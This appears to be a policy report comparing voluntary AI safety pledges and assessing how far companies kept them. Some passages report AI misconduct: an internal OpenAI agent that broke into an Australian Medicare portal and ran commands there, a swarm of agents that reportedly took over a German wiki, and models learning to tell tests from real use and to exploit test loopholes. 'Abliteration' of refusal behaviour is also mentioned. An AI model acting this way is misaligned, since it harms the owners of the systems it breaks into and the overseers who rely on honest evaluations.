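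A company could satisfy all these conditions with a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. For example, it could pledge to stop only for a model able to design a new pandemic virus without human help. That threshold would be clear and testable, but it would not cover a model that could help a trained biologist design one. The signatories did not agree on a list of severe risks or a minimum level of caution, so two of them could test equally dangerous models and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its pledge.

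The pledge also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons. Companies needed this flexibility because tests designed for the models of 2024 were bound to become too easy to teach them much. But the clause also lets a company whose model has crossed a threshold raise the threshold, explain the change publicly, and release the model. The promise to stop therefore depends on the company's willingness to keep its own rules when following them becomes expensive.

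There is still a case for letting companies set thresholds first. Governments had none to offer in May 2024, and the ministers who planned to develop some did not produce a proposal in time for the Paris summit. If the companies had waited for official thresholds, there might be no published ones. Once a company publishes a threshold, journalists, employees and legislators can compare it with those of competitors and notice when it changes. That is a weaker check than an inspection, but it is more than anyone could do when companies kept their release decisions entirely private.

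### The deadline and the missing inspector

The companies agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France, which turned out to be almost nine months away. They set no deadline for their other commitments. Outsiders can easily check a company's website to see whether it has published a framework, but judging whether the framework is any good takes longer.

The deadline meant little for the four late signatories. The British government added them on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened on 10 February. A company that already had a framework could publish it in that time, but one that did not could hardly write a serious policy on catastrophic risk. The pledge sets no separate date for companies that join later, so a company signing today would be promising to publish its framework by a summit that has already happened.

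No outside body checks compliance, and the companies did not appoint anyone to collect the frameworks, compare them or rule on whether a company had kept its promises. Under the seventh commitment, companies share confidential details with their home governments, but only as appropriate. Under the eighth, they explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part, so a company can comply by saying that outsiders don't.

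In public, the British government did not treat this as a gap. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The article also included a call for governments to agree on "red lines", the points at which AI development would become unacceptably dangerous to the public. The Seoul companies had instead agreed that each would set its own. The next section covers how many of them published a framework on time and what they did with it afterwards.

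### The Chinese industry commitments

Five of the best-known Chinese developers (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent) never signed the Seoul pledge, but all five signed a Chinese counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, seventeen companies signed at first. The Chinese pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry.

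Western observers noticed the resemblance to the Seoul commitments at once. AI Frontiers wrote that the Chinese commitments "closely mirror" them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, pointed to similar language on red-teaming for severe threats, on openness about what frontier models can do, and on organising companies so that someone is responsible for security. It thought the similarity could help companies worldwide converge further.

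AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives a fuller list of the contents. AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies run by researchers at Georgetown University, and its summary lists six items: safety and risk-management teams, rigorous model testing, data protection, infrastructure security, transparency and safety research. They compare with the Seoul text as follows.

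| Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, as AGORA and Carnegie describe them |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming for severe threats |
| Risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, during training (1) | Rigorous model testing |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk (2) | No counterpart |
| Protections that keep risks within the thresholds (3) | Risk management in general |
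| Stop if protections cannot keep risks below the thresholds (4) | No counterpart |
| Investment in better methods (5) | Safety research |
| Internal responsibilities and resources (6) | Safety and risk-management teams |
| Public information on how the company keeps its commitments (7); on capabilities and limits | Transparency about capabilities and limits |
| Explanation of how outsiders take part, if at all (8) | No counterpart |
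| Security for unreleased model weights | Infrastructure security |
| No counterpart | Data protection |

The two pledges overlap most on red-teaming, reporting on capabilities and guarding models against theft. The Seoul pledge lists these at the start as common practices, and the American companies had already accepted them in 2023. Seoul added a system of thresholds, ending in a promise to abandon a dangerous model. Neither AGORA's nor Carnegie's summary of the Chinese text mentions anything similar. Both summaries are short, but they would probably have mentioned such a promise if the text contained one.

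This affects which actions count as breaking a pledge. If a Chinese company tested a model, found that it gave serious help with weapons, reported the finding and released the model anyway, it would have acted recklessly but still done the testing and reporting it promised. A Seoul signatory in the same position would at least have to show that the risk was below its own threshold, or explain why it had moved the threshold.

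The Chinese pledge may have at least as much influence on the companies that signed it. AGORA describes it as encouraging industry self-regulation, but the alliance belongs to an institute under the ministry that oversees much of the industry. A Chinese company may have practical reasons to please that ministry, an incentive that publishing a pledge on a British website does not create. China also already had binding rules on generative AI when the companies signed. Any informal pressure from the ministry is hard to measure from outside, and it could serve other official aims as easily as safety.

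AGORA's database labels the Chinese commitments "enacted" and the Seoul ones, recorded in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), "proposed". A reader could conclude that China had passed a law while the Seoul companies were still considering their commitments. Both sets are voluntary promises, and any effect they have began when the companies announced them.

The convergence Carnegie hopes for is most plausible in testing. Companies that have promised to red-team their models could compare methods without first agreeing on politics. Agreeing on which test results should prevent a release would be much harder, and the Chinese and Seoul texts have little in common on that question.

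### New Delhi: usage data and languages

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 are much shorter. Indian developers such as Sarvam adopted them alongside international frontier companies, and there are only two:

1. to improve the understanding of how people use AI, by sharing anonymised and aggregated findings that can inform policy on jobs, skills and the economy;
2. to strengthen the testing of AI systems across languages and cultures, so that they work well in more countries.

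The first pledge, on usage data, has almost nothing to do with safety in the sense used at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The data might help a government plan training schemes by showing which occupations use AI most, but it would not show whether a model could help attack a power grid. Usage data could in principle also reveal misuse, but the companies offered it to inform economic policy.

The second commitment has more bearing on safety than its wording suggests. Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may grant it in a language that its developer tested less. A company that took the commitment seriously could close this gap. But the companies did not say that the tests had to cover dangerous abilities, so another company could keep the commitment by measuring how well its model answers questions about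 farming in Marathi, which is useful to farmers but has no bearing on weapons.

The two New Delhi commitments do not withdraw the Seoul pledge, so companies that signed both pledges remain committed to their thresholds. But New Delhi was the first summit after the Seoul deadline, and its company pledge does not commit signatories to reporting how the thresholds are working. This is consistent with the declaration that governments adopted at the same summit, which omits severe risk.

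### The White House's "morally binding" commitment

Two of the 2026 pledges came from outside the summit series. The September 2026 White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is described as "morally binding".

The phrase "morally binding" has no technical meaning in law. If a company breaks a contract, the other party can sue, and if it breaks a statute, a regulator may be able to fine it. A company that breaks a moral obligation must answer to its critics, customers and perhaps staff. The same is true of a company that breaks the Seoul commitments, since anyone who makes a sincere promise has some moral duty to keep it. Calling a pledge morally binding therefore adds no further obligation.

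The phrase "morally binding" may still matter in public argument. Companies that miss a voluntary target often explain that it was only an aspiration, and a company that has accepted the word "binding" would find that excuse awkward. The risk is that readers remember "binding" and forget "morally". Sunak similarly announced a "landmark agreement" on testing at Bletchley that was, on paper, a chair's statement.

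### The Paris Call

The most recent pledge, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), is a joint text of governments and companies, signed by heads of state and government and chief executives. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the pledge at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. The Paris Call is separate from the Paris Statement of February 2025.

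The membership differs between two published lists. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia and Sakana AI). Four civil society groups also supported the text, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the Canadian page, the text was still open to endorsement. By the next morning, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries. It lists only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which could reflect a withdrawal or a clerical error.

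The absentees matter more than the exact number of signatories. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Only five of the twenty Seoul companies signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the other signatories are not frontier developers in the usual sense. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, so promises about loss of control require little of them.

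Britain's signature is some evidence against the suspicion that it follows the United States at these meetings. Britain had refused to sign the Paris Statement of 2025, partly on the grounds that the text did not deal adequately with national security. The Paris Call covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Britain signed it although the United States did not, as one would expect if Britain's earlier objection was sincere.

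#### What the signatories promised

Under the first of three headings, governments, researchers and developers commit to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Each signatory presumably decides for itself which findings are sensitive. Still, the repository is one of the easier promises to check, because people can see in a year whether it exists.

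The second heading, responsibility, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This promise adds something only where an authority has recognised a standard without making it compulsory. Companies already have to comply with standards that are law, and if a country has no standards, there is nothing to comply with.

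Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, without the exception for commercial secrets that the Seoul companies included in their pledge. They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practice. These conditions give a reluctant company plenty of leeway. Developers also commit to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

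This last promise goes further than the Seoul commitments by covering models used inside the company. A company may run its strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and an accident could happen during that time too. But the promise does not cover copies outside the company's control, and several signatories publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot shut down those downloaded copies. The developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing the part of a model's internal workings that makes it refuse harmful requests, but this acknowledgment does not commit them to any action.

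The Paris signatories promised to build a shutdown mechanism, but they also did not say when a company must use it. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised to stop at a threshold, but not to build such a mechanism. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed both pledges, so they could reasonably be expected to tie the mechanism to the threshold. Google and Meta have signed only the Seoul pledge.

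The third heading covers warnings about serious incidents. Macron announced afterwards that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better sharing of alerts. In the detailed text, the signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. A company could have a serious accident and tell no other signatory without clearly breaching this passage. In the same part of the text, governments made a firmer promise to provide secure and confidential channels that whistleblowers, including company employees, could use without fear of retaliation. A government that has set up no such channel in a few years will have broken that promise.

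The Canadian copy lists the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the French and Dutch copies add "verification". None of the promises that follow explicitly provides for verification, and no body is responsible for carrying it out. Governments are among the signatories, but the text is not a treaty. It has no clauses on ratification or entry into force, and the Dutch government filed it as a "diplomatic statement".

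#### The objection that it lacks teeth

Stanciuc reported that the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an independent French research group concerned with major risks from AI, said the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement. Stanciuc also pointed out that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had made a similar complaint after the New Delhi summit, in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

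AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued seven weeks before the Paris meeting, shows more clearly what the group wanted instead. In it, CeSIA and two other organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which then builds better AI again. The Paris Call contains no such limit and does not mention self-improvement, although its passages on autonomy and internal use cover related subjects.

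CeSIA is right about enforcement, since the signatories named no penalty, deadline or reporting date. But AI Safety Connect, which published the September statement, supported the Paris Call, so people who wanted the same limit in September disagreed in November about whether a weaker text was worth having. Its value depends largely on whether governments write standards. The companies have publicly promised to follow them strictly, so if governments do write them, the companies will find it harder to argue that they are unnecessary. That promise is the strictest in the Paris Call, but it will never apply to anyone if governments write no standards.

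The table puts the five questions from the start to the Seoul, Chinese, New Delhi and Paris texts.

| Question | Seoul (2024) | Chinese alliance (2024) | New Delhi (2026) | Paris Call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty? | No | No | No | No |
| Who has promised? | 20 companies | 17 companies at first | Indian and international developers | 9 or 10 companies, and 9 governments by the second day |
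| Specific, with a deadline? | A published framework by February 2025; each company sets its own thresholds | Named practices, but no thresholds | Two general aims, no date | Shutdown mechanisms, a public repository and whistleblower channels, no date |
| Outside check? | Only if the company arranges one | Self-regulation | None | Independent evaluation "as appropriate"; national authorities where they have standards |
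| Consequence of a breach? | Criticism | Criticism, perhaps informal official pressure | Criticism | Criticism, unless a national law also applies |

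## How far companies have kept their pledges

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul pledge have published a safety framework. Six have published nothing of the kind, and IBM and Samsung have published documents that don't qualify as one. It is much harder to tell whether the twelve follow their frameworks, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Several have rewritten their frameworks since 2025, and four leading developers have weakened their promises to stop.

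### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list of companies' safety frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's framework was a draft, which the company replaced with a final version in August.

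METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, without a policy on severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones.

None of the eight caught up that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists the same twelve companies. The six were still missing from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) when it was updated after February 2026. The Future of Life Institute still urges Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish full frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. These are the clearest breaches of the Seoul pledge, and they seem to have had few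 consequences for the companies. Mistral signed the Paris Call in November 2026.

### Did the pledge cause the frameworks?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that three signatories had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, the month of the summit. The Seoul pledge can't have caused the first two. The summit series might have encouraged them, since Anthropic published six weeks before the Bletchley meeting, but METR was already promoting such frameworks.

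The timing of the other frameworks is better evidence that the pledge had an effect. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) found only four frameworks that September: the original three and one from Magic, which had not yet signed. Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories therefore had no framework that met the paper's definition four months after signing. By the following March, seven of the thirteen had published one, as had Nvidia, which signed in February. Several came out in the days around the Paris summit, and then no further company published one for at least nine months. The deadline is the obvious explanation for this timing.

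A comparison with companies that didn't sign supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed in Seoul nor published a framework. Magic is the exception, since it published its framework seven months before signing. But companies choose whether to sign, and those already planning a framework risked less by promising one.

Legislation may also have led companies to publish their frameworks. The European Union had adopted its AI Act by then, and companies may have expected to need one anyway. But Mistral, the signatory based in the EU, did not publish one, which suggests that legislation was not the main reason. The Seoul pledge probably caused about eight companies to publish when they did, and some of them might never have done so without it. New laws are a more likely explanation than the pledge for the longer versions that companies published in 2026.

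### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company. One criterion is that a company states the most risk it will accept from each danger, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or a sum of money for cyberattacks.

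A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% for a decent treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Scores are low partly because the field is young, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting practices already in use. The three frameworks that predate the Seoul summit average 29%, while the eight that the pledge probably prompted average 16%.

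All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. They tended to use words such as "severe" without defining them. This weakness bears directly on the Seoul pledge, whose signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. The companies did even worse on measures against loss of control, with a median score of 6%. They mostly described research they hoped to do.

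The study's criteria go far beyond the Seoul pledge and include internal auditors and a dedicated risk officer. A company could therefore keep its promises in full and still score badly, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that it kept 18% of them. The method can also be too generous, because companies get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The study discloses that SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

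### Grading what companies do

The best study of whether companies kept their promises concerns an older pledge, the 2023 White House commitments, much of which the Seoul companies repeated. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the public documents of all 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met.

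The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of a practice, which does not show that the company broke a promise. The companies had not promised to publish proof of most of these practices, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some scores were also too generous, as companies that do not generate audio or images got full marks for watermarking them. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, compared with about half expected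 by chance. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more subjective. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, including the companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They graded against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, and each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the grades, which gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral a failing grade.

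The institute couldn't check the companies' claims, and it keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the survey, so their grades may reflect missing answers as well as poor practice. The index also has an indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, which none of the pledges asked companies to do, so it measures agreement with the institute's view of safety as well as whether companies kept their promises.

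| Company | Safety framework | Framework score (SaferAI) | White House pledge score | Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | 83% | C |
| Google | May 2024 | 20% | 77% | C |
| Magic | July 2024 | 11% | – | – |
| G42 | By March 2025 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | By March 2025 | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Microsoft | By March 2025 | 18% | 73% | – |
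| Amazon | By March 2025 | 18% | 67% | – |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | 16% | 50% | – |
| xAI | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | 16% | – | F |
| Naver | By March 2025 | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | By March 2025 | 8% | 43% | – |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices only | – | 53% | – |
| Samsung | For AI on devices only | – | – | – |
| Inflection AI | None | – | 37% | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | – | – | D- |
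| Mistral AI | None | – | – | F |
| MiniMax, 01.AI, Technology Innovation Institute | None | – | – | – |
| *Did not sign in Seoul:* Alibaba | None | – | – | D- |
| *Did not sign in Seoul:* DeepSeek | None | – | – | F |

On the index's scale, where a C is worth 2 points, Zhipu scored 0.88 and Mistral 0.33. Both signed in Seoul but published no framework. Alibaba, which didn't sign in Seoul, scored 0.87, and DeepSeek, which also didn't, scored 0.47. These grades provide no evidence that signing alone is associated with safer conduct, but four companies are too few to prove much, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed the Chinese industry pledge.

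### Publishing a framework and following it

Few companies have agreed to let outsiders check whether they follow their frameworks. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues read, only G42 and Anthropic committed to regular outside reviews of compliance. Anthropic limited its reviews to procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the company had written a risk report but not judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

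Some evidence suggests that companies act on severe risks when they find them. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, before releasing Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, in June 2026. This is broadly what a company keeping the Seoul pledge would do, but Anthropic might have done it without a pledge, since companies have their own reasons to stop criminals from using their products to break into banks.

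xAI offers a contrary example. In its framework it had committed to share the results of its evaluations, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what the model can do.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it described the model as better than its competitors. When Fortune (2025) asked in April about the missing card, a spokesperson said the model had undergone "pre-release testing". Google published a six-page card on 16 April. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to external testers but did not name them.

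In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust", Fortune (2025) reported. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Britain's safety institute and other outsiders had tested the model. It acknowledged that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

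PauseAI's (2025) letter relies on several of the Seoul commitments, and the case for a breach is stronger under some than others. The companies had promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. They had promised to take account of outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google could release the model before the British institute had seen it without breaking that promise. They had also promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, but had set no deadline, although a card that comes three weeks after the release is late by any ordinary standard.

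Google probably did break the eighth commitment, to explain how outsiders take part, at least until August. Its first card had nothing on this, and its correction added only a phrase. The public learned of the British institute's role five months after the release, because a journalist asked. The lawmakers' broader accusation is fair as a complaint about the spirit of the pledge, but the signatories could have prevented most of the dispute by agreeing to publish a card on the day of release.

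### Rewritten frameworks and weaker promises to stop

The Seoul pledge allows companies to change their frameworks if they publish and explain the changes. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind and found that both had weakened some passages without a clear justification.

In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to let outside teams test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. In the final version, published in August, xAI wrote only that it "may" do these things, and it removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks. xAI had published the draft in response to the Seoul deadline, though it could argue that a draft is not binding. Dropping a threshold just after a model has passed it, without a clear explanation, is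 hard to reconcile with the pledge.

Google DeepMind's changes in 2025 were more mixed. The company had previously set one threshold at the point where AI doubled the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The new threshold is AI "substantially accelerating" research from historical rates, which is much harder to test. The company also replaced a promise to update its safety arguments with a statement that it may do so. But it extended the framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and use inside the company, and the Future of Life Institute credited it for these additions.

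Anthropic made the most discussed change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, explains. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a version of the policy without that commitment. The new version recommends safety measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone, and adds risk reports with provisions for external review.

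Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of two years' experience with the policy and said it would make the company's decisions more transparent. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons for the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

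Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for changes, and Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public explanation with the other companies' silence. Anthropic also promised at Seoul not to go ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and there is no public evidence that it has broken this promise. But the Seoul companies were supposed to build the promise into their frameworks, and Anthropic has removed the unconditional version from its own.

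The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Some companies have made their decisions depend on what others do. Google DeepMind may now consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, so a model would not cross it if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

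A serious argument for such clauses is that if one careful company stops and the others carry on, the world is hardly safer, and that company loses its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they support the option of slowing or pausing, provided that other leading companies stop too, on terms that everyone can verify. But when every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard can become an excuse for the rest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement.

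The argument about competitors is less persuasive because the companies already knew they had rivals when they signed the promise to stop in May 2024, and that promise made no exception for competition. A promise to stop only if everyone else does may be wiser, but the companies did not make their promise conditional in that way.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the company's researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.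 It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, read parts of the server's program files, and created a small test file.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
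| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. It emailed the report to an address where the public can report security flaws, and the Australian government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

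*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Albanese called the situation "unacceptable". He also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the breach, but said it had learned of it only in August, during a review of "misaligned model activity". This accounts for the first 54 days of the delay but leaves the remaining 29 unexplained.

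The incident was serious, but OpenAI does not seem to have broken a specific promise by reporting it late. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not promise to tell the victims of an accident, or to report one within a certain time. The closest commitment is the 2023 White House pledge, in which OpenAI and others agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities with companies and governments, but did not specify which governments or how soon. OpenAI is also part of an industry agreement on sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but that covers exchanges between AI companies.

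OpenAI had disclosed in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The institute published this in July, before OpenAI found the breach. In the same edition, the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company, rather than afterwards.

OpenAI was also slow to disclose another case besides the Medicare one. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

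OpenAI has since signed the Paris Call, but the Call would not have required it to email the Australian government any sooner. Albanese ordered an urgent review of how Australia responds to such incidents and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. His government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

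## The safety institutes and the scientific report the summits set up

Most of what outsiders know about a company's safety work comes from the company itself. At the early summits, governments tried to change this by getting experts of their own. Leaders at Bletchley Park asked for a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and several governments founded safety institutes to test advanced models. This work continues between summits. But since 2025, the United States has declined to back the report and has left its own institute short of money and leaders.

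### The International AI Safety Report

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. The British government commissioned it, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. Staff at Britain's safety institute run the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

More than 30 people, mostly from universities, research institutes and charities, write the report. None of the writers named in the 2026 edition works for a frontier developer. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel. Australia's member was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*.

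The writers show early drafts to specialists in each subject. They then send a full draft to the panel, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate", so a government or company that objects to a sentence can't remove it.

Governments approve the UN climate panel's main summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. The International AI Safety Report has not gone through this process and states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

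The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues present it as a summary of evidence for policymakers, and the advisory panel endorses no approach to regulation. This probably helps keep the panel together. China, the European Union and India regulate AI in very different ways, and they might not have nominated experts to a body that would tell them which approach was right. But a government can also welcome the report and do nothing, without rejecting any specific advice.

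Bengio's team published an interim version of the report in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated panel members for the first edition. The second edition had members from 29 countries, including China. Only the United States was missing, and Bengio confirmed that Washington had declined to back the second edition.

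Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable models, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

This edition of the International AI Safety Report found that models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. This is a problem for the safety institutes because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. The report also found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

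A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To keep the report current, the team had published two short updates between the full editions, in October and November 2025.

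The report has had little visible effect on what governments declare. Both full editions came out within weeks of a summit, and both summits adopted texts that don't mention severe risk. In the clearest case, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that thresholds for dangerous capabilities were a practical way to reduce serious failures. The declaration his government negotiated for that month's summit doesn't mention thresholds. The report may still have influenced officials who design tests or draft laws, but that would be much harder to trace.

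### The institutes and their network

Britain and the United States set up their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, but the British one grew out of an existing government taskforce on frontier AI.

The summits played a larger part in creating the network that connects the institutes. It began with the annex to the Seoul Declaration, a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its mission statement in San Francisco. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join as separate members. Kenya joined although it had not signed the leaders' text.

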